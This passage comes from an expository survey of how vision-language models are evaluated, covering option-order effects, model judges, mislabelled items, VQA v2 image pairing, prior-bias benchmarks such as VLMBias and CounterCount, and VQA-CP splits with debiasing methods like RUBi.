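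The drawback is that the test becomes harder to pass as the number of options grows. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right in each round would pass all four rounds of a four-round test 81% of the time, and all seven rounds of a seven-round test 70% of the time. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on Japanese comics with up to seven options per question, therefore adds a second score for questions with more options, based on the model's most frequent answer across the rounds.

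The order of the options still affects stronger models, though much less. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models each question with the options in six orders and counted the questions on which a model's chosen answer changed at least once. It changed on 9% of questions with ChatGPT 5.5, 11% with Gemini-Pro 3.1, 13% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 79% with the smallest Qwen3.5-VL model. Two of the three question sets were text-only, and some of the changes would have happened without reordering, because a model's answers vary between runs.

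Reasoning before answering seems to reduce position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), another text-only study, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias for almost all models. Without such reasoning, the bias can be large. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), Zhang read the answers of seven small vision-language models directly from the probabilities they gave to the option letters. Reversing the options changed 30–45% of the answers on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions, and 3.5–36% on the other datasets.

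Circular evaluation does not correct for the effects of how the options are laid out. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 48 layouts that differed only in details such as "A." or "(a)", and commas or line breaks between options. The models' rankings changed often, even though every test used circular evaluation. On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, LLaVA-OV went from second-last to first between two layouts, with a difference of nearly 50 points.

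Researchers traced part of the variation in accuracy between answer layouts to the way models split text into units before processing it. Some models treat "(A" as a single unit, so their input never contains the bare letter "A" that they are supposed to answer with. Models that keep the letter separate, such as Gemma-3, varied least. Newer models were also affected. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy on V*Bench, a test of finding details in large images, ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% depending on the layout.

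### Removing the options

The most direct way to measure how much the options help is to remove them. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI, January 2026) did this with 27 open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The paper, from a company that curates training data, introduced DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of 33 existing datasets. On AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, the models averaged 77.56% with the options and 40.53% without them. The best model on the multiple-choice version scored nearly 35 points lower without the options.

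Guessing explains less than half of this fall. If the models knew 40.53% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, they would score about 55%, which leaves about 22 points of the fall unexplained. Some of those points probably came from eliminating implausible options or recognising an answer the model could not have produced itself. The new format may also have lowered scores, because a question can become vague without its options, and the language model that marked the free-form answers may have rejected some that were right.

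Some questions don't work without their options. In LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, the options are themselves pictures. Many questions in MMBench and MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of high-resolution images, don't make clear what kind of answer is expected until the reader sees the options. Others ask for the number of objects in a crowded scene, and the options test only whether the model can tell tens from hundreds. DatologyAI kept these datasets as multiple choice and recommends circular evaluation wherever a question needs its options.

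Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark and get the same mark every time, but the format may rank models differently than free-form questions would. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on V*Bench and 0.09 on A-OKVQA.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that decides whether a free-form answer matches the reference. Even multiple-choice tests sometimes need one, because a model may describe its choice instead of giving the letter. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to match such answers to the options, the score of one model, VisualGLM-6B, rose from 39.9% to 63.1%. In a sample of about 420 answers that simple rules could not interpret, GPT-4 chose the same option as people 91.5% of the time.

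In 2023, Mañas and colleagues built a judge that receives the question, the reference answers, the model's answer and eight worked examples. It writes a reason and then a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It does not receive the image, and adding a description of the image made little difference. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, its scores correlated at 0.69 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. It corrected many of the errors that VQA accuracy makes with synonyms, but it accepted some uninformative answers, such as "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?"

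Automatic judges have improved since then. *VISTAQA* (2026) compared automatic and human verdicts on 250 free-form answers, about half of them correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 93.2% of the answers, while exact matching agreed on 52.0%, about the rate expected by chance. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), the judge agreed with a human marker on 96.5% of 200 answers about medical images.

A judge that marks a few percent of answers wrongly can raise or lower scores by several points. The medical judge was too strict and lowered scores by 2.6 points on one dataset and 4.6 on another. The judge in *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in vision-language models, was too lenient. On answers that a simple rule could check, it accepted wrong ones in 5.4% of cases and rejected right ones in 1.0%, which raised accuracy by about 5 points. Three systems that wrote long justifications dropped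 out of the top ten when the rule replaced the judge. When two papers use different judges, a difference of a few points between their models may therefore come only from the judging.

Judges also make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than others. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, individual judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the reference. Exact matching rejects these answers too. The judges were also lenient towards the strongest models. Two judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5.

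For longer answers, benchmark builders often write a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. This breaks a vague judgement into smaller ones and shows where an answer lost marks. It does not make the judge's decisions reliable, and adding more judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one judge made on HealthBench, a text-only benchmark of health questions. Three other judges repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the paper's main comparisons, the middle verdict of the three was never more accurate than the best single judge.

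### Wrong labels

All these methods assume that the reference answer is right and that the image shows what the question asks about. To check this, DatologyAI took the items that all 27 models got wrong and gave each one to GPT-5.2 with its image and reference answer. It discarded an item if GPT-5.2 judged the reference answer wrong, the question ambiguous or the image resolution too low. This removed 42.07% of the spatial reasoning items, almost all of them from MME-RealWorld's driving and video-surveillance images. It also removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, and 17.2% of ChartQA Pro, a harder set of chart questions, but only 3.04% of items across all the datasets and 0.7% of VQA v2.

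These percentages are not error rates, because GPT-5.2 checked only items that every model had failed. A wrong label went unnoticed if even one of the 27 models gave the same wrong answer. By the formula above, that would almost always happen on four-option questions if the models guessed at random. Real models tend to make the same errors, so the chance is lower, but some wrong labels must have been missed. So the 0.7% for VQA v2 is a poor estimate of how many of its labels are wrong.

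GPT-5.2 may also have discarded good items. DatologyAI instructed it to mark a label as invalid whenever it was uncertain, because the company had plenty of data and preferred losing a good item to keeping a bad one. But these items were by design those that no model had solved, and the judge is likely to be uncertain most often on the questions it finds hardest. DatologyAI acknowledges that the judge may sometimes mistake specialised but valid reasoning for a defect. Each such mistake removes a question that could have shown a future model doing something new. It also tilts the benchmark towards questions on which GPT-5.2 agrees with the label, which may favour GPT-5.2 and similar models.

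*Answer with Evidence* (2026) put deliberate errors in 200 items about traffic scenes and asked two sizes of Qwen3-VL to find them. The models caught 27% and 51% of the items in which the marked image regions came from another scene, and about half of those with a wrong count. GPT-5.2 may do better, but its verdicts need the same kind of check before anyone uses them to measure label quality.

Liu and colleagues also flagged the MMBench items that every model failed, but people checked them and removed only those that were wrong. This is slower, and it too leaves unchecked the items on which some model was marked right. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, has a similar gap. Its corrections come from questions where one system answered confidently but was marked wrong, and according to the paper, the overall error rate is unknown because nobody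 has checked a random sample. In roughly 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key but nobody could prove the key wrong, so the key's answers stayed.

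## Asking the same question about a different image

A system that always answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana will be wrong if the test also includes a photograph of a green one. A benchmark builder can pair any question with a second image that changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues had workers edit clip-art scenes to make such pairs. Photographs were harder to edit, so for VQA v2, released in 2017, Goyal and colleagues searched for a second photograph instead.

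### Building VQA v2

The researchers started from VQA v1 and tried to pair every photograph and question in it with a second photograph. For each original photograph, a program found the 24 others with the most similar values in a late layer of VGGNet, the object-recognition network in the 2015 baseline. A worker saw these 24 with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. The question made sense if everything it assumed was true of the new photograph, so "What is the woman doing?" needed a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the reference.

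For 22% of the questions, about 135,000, workers found nothing suitable among the 24 candidate images. Often the object in the question was so small in the original image that photographs with a similar overall look didn't contain it. In other cases, the answer rarely varies. Workers could not find a banana that wasn't yellow, and Goyal and colleagues doubted that COCO had any photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" would be "yes". So some of the questions with the strongest language priors stayed unbalanced.

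The search also failed in about 9% of cases because the ten workers' most common answer to the new photograph was the same as the original answer. Either people disagreed or the worker who picked the photograph had made a mistake.

The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as VQA v1. Answers became less predictable from a question's opening words, and their average entropy across question types rose by 56%. In answers to "What sport" questions, "baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis", and "frisbee", "surfing" and other sports made up a larger share.

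### The first results

Goyal and colleagues trained and tested existing models on the old and the new data. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent on the validation sets. For the third column of scores, they cut the new training set to about the size of the old one.

| System | Trained on old, tested on old | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on new (cut to old size), tested on new | Trained on all new, tested on new |
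|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| 2015 baseline | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| HieCoAtt (attention) | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| MCB (2016 challenge winner) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The question-only model scored 6.8 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and the three models that were also given the image scored 6.1 to 6.8 points lower. Such similar drops would be expected if the lost points had come from language priors, which all four models had learned from the same questions. The drops were largest on yes/no questions, where MCB's accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, it fell from 51.19% to 47.90%.

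Priors may not explain the whole drop, though. The new photographs are also harder for these models because the program chose them for having VGGNet features similar to those of the originals, and the baseline and HieCoAtt also use VGGNet features.

Training on the new data helped the models that used the image much more than it helped the question-only model. With the amount of training data held constant, the question-only model gained 0.07 points and MCB, which used the image, gained 1.9. With all the new data, MCB led the question-only model by 16.1 points, compared with 12.2 on the old dataset, so using the image improved scores more on the new benchmark.

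Asking the same question about a different image was also expected to separate models better. In the 2016 challenge on VQA v1, the top four entries' scores differed by at most 0.15 points on yes/no questions but by up to 7.03 points on "other" questions. Goyal and colleagues suspected that language priors had led very different models to nearly the same yes/no score.

A smaller experiment tested whether a model could pick the partner photograph itself. A standard VQA model gave each of the 24 candidates a probability for the original answer, and the program ranked the candidates from least to most probable. The worker's choice was among the top five 21.65% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. Some of the unchosen candidates were probably just as good, which limits any method's score. Still, simply ranking the photographs by similarity to the original put the worker's choice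 in the top five 42.84% of the time, and a model that Goyal and colleagues trained for the task did so 43.39% of the time.

### Why a question-only model still got 43%

If every question had two photographs with different answers, a question-only model would have to get one of each two wrong, and its score could not exceed 50%. VQA v2 does not quite reach that state. The figures above are enough to estimate how well a perfect guesser could do, meaning one that knows the most common answer to every question but never receives an image. Start with 100 questions from VQA v1:

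| Questions from VQA v1 | Items in VQA v2 | Items the guesser gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 22 with no second photograph | 22 | 22 |
| 7 with a second photograph but the same answer | 14 | 14 |
| 71 with a second photograph and a different answer | 142 | 71 |
| Total: 100 | 178 | 107 |

The guesser gets 107 of 178 items right, or about 60%. About 40 of these 60 percentage points come from getting one photograph right in each balanced pair, and balancing cannot remove them as long as each answer is scored separately. The other 20 come from the questions that Goyal and colleagues could not balance.

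This estimate assumes that each item has one right answer and that there is no partial credit. Under VQA accuracy, one answer can score on both photographs of a pair, which raises the ceiling. For example, "tan" can score on both if people describe one wall as "white" or "tan" and the other as "tan" or "beige". Disagreement can also lower the ceiling, because on some questions even the most common answer came from fewer than four people and so earns less than full credit.

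The estimate also assumes that the guesser can tell one question from another, but many questions have identical wording. A guesser who sees only the words "What color are the trees?" has to give the same answer for every photograph, which lowers the best possible score. No real model knows the most common answer to every test question, either. One that learns priors from the training set will miss many of the unusual ones, which probably accounts for much of the gap between 60% and 43%.

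The question-only model did well mainly on yes/no questions. On the official test set, it scored 67.01% on these questions, compared with 61.20% for always answering "yes". On "other" questions it scored 27.37%, compared with about 1% for always answering "yes".

### Marking by pair

Zhang and colleagues gave credit on their clip-art pairs only when a model answered the question correctly for both images. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer both times, so it scores zero on pairs whose answers differ. Random guessing between two answers scores 25% on average. Both would score about 50% on those pairs if each answer were marked separately.

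Goyal and colleagues measured how often HieCoAtt, one of the attention models, answered correctly for both photographs in a pair. Trained on the old data, it did so for 13.5% of the pairs, though its ordinary score on the same test set was 50.31%. Trained on the new data, it did so for 17.7%, with an ordinary score of 54.57%. It also gave the same answer to both photographs less often, for 49.4% of the pairs instead of 59.9%. But when its two answers differed, both were right only about a third of the time after either kind of training, so the new data had not made it much better at choosing the right answers.

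Marking by single question and marking by pair can differ most for middling models. If a model answers a share *p* of the single questions correctly, its pair score must lie between 2*p* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *p*. At 50%, the pair score can be anything from 0 to 50%. At 95%, it must be between 90% and 95%, so marking by pair makes little difference for a model that is nearly always right.

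Later benchmarks made strict marking their official rule. Winoground, from 2022, uses captions instead of questions. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores how well each caption fits each image, and it gets credit for the whole item only if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. The two correct combinations come first in four of the 24 possible orderings of the scores, so random scores succeed one time in six. The models of 2022 did little better.

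MMVP, a 2024 benchmark, tests the part of a vision-language model that processes the image. Many of these models use CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions, to turn the image into numbers. MMVP's image pairs look different to people but almost the same to CLIP, according to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026). The images in a pair differ in details such as which way an object faces, how many objects there are and whether a feature is present. The benchmark has 300 questions in 150 pairs, and according to *ESC* (2026), both images in a pair come with the same question and the same options, such as "Open" and "Closed". If CLIP's numbers for two images are nearly identical, the rest of the model has little information to distinguish them and can easily give the same answer twice.

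In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that processes images with CLIP, got 35 of the 150 pairs right (23.33%), slightly fewer than the 37 or 38 expected from coin-tossing. Retraining CLIP raised this to 37 pairs, and further training the model's language part as well raised it to 51. Most of the improvement came when the language part also learned to use the better image features, so poor features were only part of the problem.

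*AMVICC* (2026) tested 11 more recent models on MMVP. Newer models were not always better. On single questions about viewpoint and perspective, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 55.56%, slightly above chance. Meta's older Llama 3.2 90B scored at least 80% on single questions in all nine of the benchmark's categories, and at least 70% on pairs in every category except counting. But differences within a category mean little, because the nine categories share 300 questions.

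NaturalBench, also from 2024, pairs two images with two questions. The correct answer to each question changes with the image, and if the first question's answers are "yes" then "no", the second's are "no" then "yes". A model gets credit for the group only if all four answers are right. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) points out that a model that ignores the image gets 50% of the individual questions right but none of the groups. Always answering "yes" scores the same, and guessing at random on yes/no questions gets one group in 16 right on average.

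Strict marking leaves fewer results to average. A test with 585 complete NaturalBench groups contains 2,340 answers, but the group score averages only 585 outcomes, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way. For MMVP's 150 pairs, the margin is about eight points. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* had this problem when it compared ways of training models to rely on the image. One method had the best group score on five of eight models and the second best on the other three, but its margin of error overlapped with those of all the other methods.

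### Hiding or replacing the object

Researchers can damage or edit the original image instead of finding a second one, then check whether the model's answer changes. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with seven open vision-language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Most of their tests used 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. POPE is designed to catch models that report objects that aren't there.

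A vision-language model converts an image into units called image tokens. Lan and colleagues first deleted some of these tokens at random before they reached the language part of the model. With 75% of them gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%, or about nine of the 300 questions. Two larger models did not get steadily worse as the deletions increased, and they did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

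This evidence is weaker than it seems because the image encoder mixes information from all parts of the image before it outputs the tokens. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, a quarter of the tokens may therefore still describe nearly the whole scene, so they also blacked out parts of the image. With three quarters of it black, the seven models scored 76–81% on POPE, compared with 94–98% on the full image. With the whole image black, they scored 50–57%, about the chance level. So the models did use the image, and blacking out three quarters of it reduced their lead over guessing by between a third and two fifths.

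A person might do about as well. Someone who can see one corner of a kitchen can make a good guess about whether there is an oven in the rest of it, and a tiny, blurred photograph is often enough to tell whether it contains a dog. A high score on a mostly hidden image shows that the question can be answered from a coarse impression of the scene. This makes POPE a poor test of fine detail, but it doesn't show that a model fails to perceive detail when a question requires it.

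The more informative experiments changed only the object the question asked about. Lan and colleagues took questions with the answer "yes", used one program to locate the object and another to trace its outline, then altered the photograph in three ways. They painted the object black, painted a black box over it and its immediate surroundings, or had Google's Gemini 3 image editor replace it with something unrelated. After the replacement, the right answer to a question such as "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" is always "no".

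| Model | "Yes" with the original image | Object painted black | Black box over the object | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two middle columns are hard to interpret. A black shape in the outline of a glove, on a baseball player's hand, is still good evidence of a glove, and a person might well answer "yes". A box hides the outline, but the player and the field remain. Only the replacement, which removes the object, makes "yes" clearly wrong. The models still answered "yes" for 27–63% of those images, so the rest of the scene was often enough to keep the answer the same.

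Lan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no". The preference for "yes" shrank after every edit, even when the answer didn't change. Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't reflect this loss of confidence. When the researchers added an "unknown" option, most of the models almost never chose it, and LLaVA never did, even when the image was entirely black.

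The replacement test covers only 117 images, which remained after Lan and colleagues discarded failed edits and checked the rest by hand. An image editor can also leave traces of the old object or replace it with something that looks like it at a glance. The models are small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones. The table shows no sign that larger models do better, though, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did slightly worse than the two smaller versions.

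### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

A model can answer a question correctly from general knowledge when the image shows what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made images that show something unusual, such as a dog with five legs, a chicken with three, an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe, a flag missing a star and a Sudoku grid with an extra row. They asked plain questions about them, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 images in seven groups, and people checked all of them and rejected the poor ones.

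The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, named every subject and gave every count correctly on 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, their average counting accuracy was 17.05%.

| Group of images | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards with a row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
| Altered brand logos | 6.13% |
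| Flags with a star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
| Grids of dots or tally marks with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, half of them altered | 50.87% |

The illusions raise the overall average because they have yes/no answers, which can be guessed, and half of them are unaltered. Without them the average is 11.4%. Across all seven groups, 75.70% of the models' answers would have been correct for the familiar version of the subject. This is the best evidence that the models were relying on prior knowledge, because a model that just counted badly would give a range of wrong numbers.

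The models also fail when they don't have to count. When Vo and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right for 25.11% of the altered images, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Asking them to ignore what they knew and rely on the image raised counting accuracy by 1.87 percentage points. Removing the background, or showing only the relevant part of the image, raised it by 21.09 points, so the surroundings seem to have triggered the familiar answer.

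To find where the information was lost, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They concluded that the encoder detected the extra leg but the language part of the model overrode it.

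People are better at the task, but their scores ranged from about 45% to about 96% when they had limited time to look. They counted animal legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

### Results on newer models

Scores on VLMBias have risen, but unevenly. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on the chessboards but only 4.76% on the animals. Grok 4 scored 17.71%, no better than the older models. *Beyond Perception Errors* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% on the game boards, where GPT-4.1 scored zero, and 33.1% on the logos, where GPT-4.1 scored 12.1%.

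On this test, a model's training data matters more than its size. Moondream-2B, which has about two billion parameters and was trained to count, got 74.36% on the animals, and a small version of Molmo, also trained to count, got 45.79%. Both scored far higher than GPT-5. Scores on a test like this can therefore rise quickly once developers train for it, without models getting better in general at weighing the image against what they know.

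*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark, PriVE-Bench, with questions in five areas, and compares scores on the original and altered images.

| Area | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, altered | Claude Sonnet 4, original | Claude Sonnet 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Whether something is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
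| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Medical images | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |
| Industrial images | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |

The edits hurt counting most, and 84.5% of GPT-5's answers on the altered counting images were the ones that prior knowledge suggested. However, GPT-5 did better on the altered industrial images than on the originals, so an edit does not always make an item harder.

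*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most carefully controlled of these benchmarks. It has 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of parts shown, such as a car with the usual four wheels and the same car with six. Most of the numbers are small, because models miscount large numbers of anything, familiar or not. Each question has four options, including the usual count and the true one.

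Averaged over 16 models, accuracy was 91.6% on the usual images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the wrong answers on the altered images, 77% were the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the usual images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, behind two open models with about 30 billion parameters that scored 62–65%. Ranking the models by their scores on the usual images would therefore not have shown which did best on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added.

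People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but the comparison with the models is slightly biased in their favor. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. These people had also passed a qualifying round in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew that unusual counts could come up. The models were not warned of this, and in the main test they had to answer without reasoning first.

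Alzahrani and colleagues tested both of these differences. Warning the models that "some images are digitally altered" raised their average on the altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning made almost no difference to people, who scored 97.8% with it. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their average by 3.8 points. The researchers did not report Sonnet 5's score with reasoning, so its score of 47.5% may understate its ability in ordinary use.

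### When trusting prior knowledge is reasonable

The models' mistakes are arguably partly sensible. Almost no photographs show a five-legged dog, and what looks like a fifth leg in a blurry picture is more likely to be a tail or a shadow. An observer with imperfect eyesight should therefore need strong evidence before reporting a fifth leg.

The odds of an unusual count after seeing the image equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the visual evidence is if the count really is unusual. The classifier of Vo and colleagues told four legs from five about 95% of the time, so when it reports five legs, the evidence favours five by about 19 to 1. If one dog picture in 1,000 really shows five legs, the odds after looking are about 19 to 999, a probability of just under 2%, and "four" is still the right answer. The experiment shows that the encoder's output contains information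 about the extra leg, but it doesn't by itself show that the language part was wrong to discount it.

The warning in CounterCount is a better test of this argument. Someone told that many of the pictures are altered should stop treating unusual counts as rare and go by the image. The warning barely changed how the models answered. People did not need the warning, which suggests that the images were clear enough that prior knowledge did not matter.

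Other evidence suggests that models adjust too little. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six vision-language models and two robot-control models contradictory cues, such as an image and a text that disagreed. The models gave more weight to the more reliable cue, but their weights shifted only 11–82% as much as those of an ideal observer, which would weight each cue by its reliability. Many of the models' answers copied the text.

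## Changing the answer frequencies between training and test

VQA v2 pairs many questions with a second photograph that changes the answer. But its training and test questions come from the same pool, so a model can still score higher by learning how common each answer is in training. A benchmark builder can remove this advantage without collecting new data by redividing the questions between training and test.

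In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues re-split both versions of the VQA dataset to create VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2, where CP stands for "changing priors". Each is a *changed-priors split*, meaning that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Most later work uses VQA-CP v2.

### How VQA-CP divides the questions

The researchers merged the training and validation parts of VQA v2, since the answers to its official test questions are secret. They then grouped the questions by type, meaning the first few words, and by reference answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to another group. Every group goes whole into either training or test, and a program decides which:

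1. It puts the current group in the test part, unless the group is already in training.
2. It lists the words in the test groups' question types and answers that no training group contains yet.
3. It finds the unassigned group that covers the most words on this list and puts it in training.
4. It stops when the test part holds about a third of the data, and puts all the remaining groups in training.

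The second and third steps give a model the chance to learn the words it will need. About 99% of the distinct words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. The photographs are also similar in both parts. The training part uses about 121,000 photographs and the test part about 98,000, which together is more than the whole dataset contains, so some photographs must appear in both parts with different questions.

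In VQA-CP v2, "white" and "black" are common answers to "What color" questions in training, while "red" is the most common in the test. For "What sport" questions, the common answer changes from "tennis" to "baseball". Each group of questions with the same type and answer goes entirely into training or the test. If the "yes" answers to one type of question go to the test, no training question of that type has "yes" as its reference answer, and a model can learn to say "yes" only from other types. This happened to "Is there a" questions in VQA-CP v1, where the usual answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test. Accuracy on them fell by about 70% for every model.

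### Scores on the new split

Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models on each dataset and tested them on the matching test questions. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| 2015 baseline | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 |
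| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

On VQA-CP v2, no pairing of question type and reference answer occurs in both the training and test sets, so the score in the first row would be zero if annotators always agreed. It is above zero because VQA accuracy also gives credit for less common annotator answers.

The accuracy of MCB, the strongest model tested, fell by 23 points, with the largest drops on questions with the fewest plausible answers. It fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing, from 37.47% to 11.96% on number questions, and from 51.76% to 40.57% on "other" questions. So MCB could often name what was in a photograph even when the training frequencies favored a different answer, but its yes/no answers depended heavily on those frequencies.

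The split also changed the models' ranking. Neural Module Networks, which assemble a network from small parts to suit each question, scored below Stacked Attention Networks on VQA v2 but above them on VQA-CP v2. Their order also reversed between VQA v1 and VQA-CP v1. The 2015 baseline and Neural Module Networks had equal scores on VQA v2 but were nearly eight points apart on VQA-CP v2, so they differed in how much they relied on priors, a difference that was not visible on the ordinary test.

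### Training models to resist the priors

Agrawal and colleagues also built a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from deciding what kind of answer the question needs. For "What color is the dog?", one part receives the question without its opening words, finds the dog and recognises concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part uses the question to predict that the answer should be a colour. GVQA then answers "black", the recognised concept that is a colour. For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", it checks for shorts on the person.

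GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for Stacked Attention Networks, the model it builds on. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions (57.99% against 38.35%). GVQA scored almost four points lower than the older model on VQA v2. It was hard to adapt to other architectures, so later researchers mostly kept existing models and changed how they trained them.

One approach uses a question-only model to reduce how much the main model learns from questions it could answer without the image. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) adds a question-only branch to a standard model during training. The branch gives each possible answer a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the main model's score for that answer by this number before calculating the loss, the penalty that drives learning. When a question asks the colour of a banana, the branch favours "yellow".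 In the paper's example, if the banana is yellow, this raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the model learns more. The researchers remove the branch after training. RUBi raised their baseline's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a similar idea in a method called Learned-Mixin. They first trained a simple model that knows only the question type, then trained the main model in combination with it:

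combined probabilities = softmax(log *p* + *g* · log *b*)

Here *p* is the main model's probabilities, *b* is the simple model's, and softmax rescales the result so that it adds up to one. The weight *g* is learned separately for each item and sets how strongly *b* affects the result. It was 5.61 for a "How many animals?" question with the answer "2", and 0.17 for a "How many birds?" question with the answer "17". Because the simple model already supplies the usual answers, the main model gains less by learning them. Researchers test the main model alone. Learned-Mixin raised the score from 39.18% to 48.69%, and to about 52% with an added penalty that stops *g* from shrinking to zero.

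Another approach trains the model to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used records of which parts of a blurred photograph people sharpened to answer the question. These records cover about 6% of the VQA data. HINT measures how strongly a small change in each region's features would affect the score of the correct answer, then trains the model to rank the regions in the same order as people did. Training only the model's attention weights to match the human records did not reduce its reliance on priors, because the later layers could still ignore the attended region. HINT scored 46.73%.

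In *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2019) noticed that a model can rely on the right region of an image and still give the wrong answer. When asked "What is the man eating?", their baseline relied on the banana but answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, finds the region that matters most to the correct answer and penalises wrong answers that depend on that region more than the correct answer does. It reached 49.5% accuracy using people's written explanations, and 48.5% using only the objects named in the questions and answers.

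### Guidance towards the wrong regions

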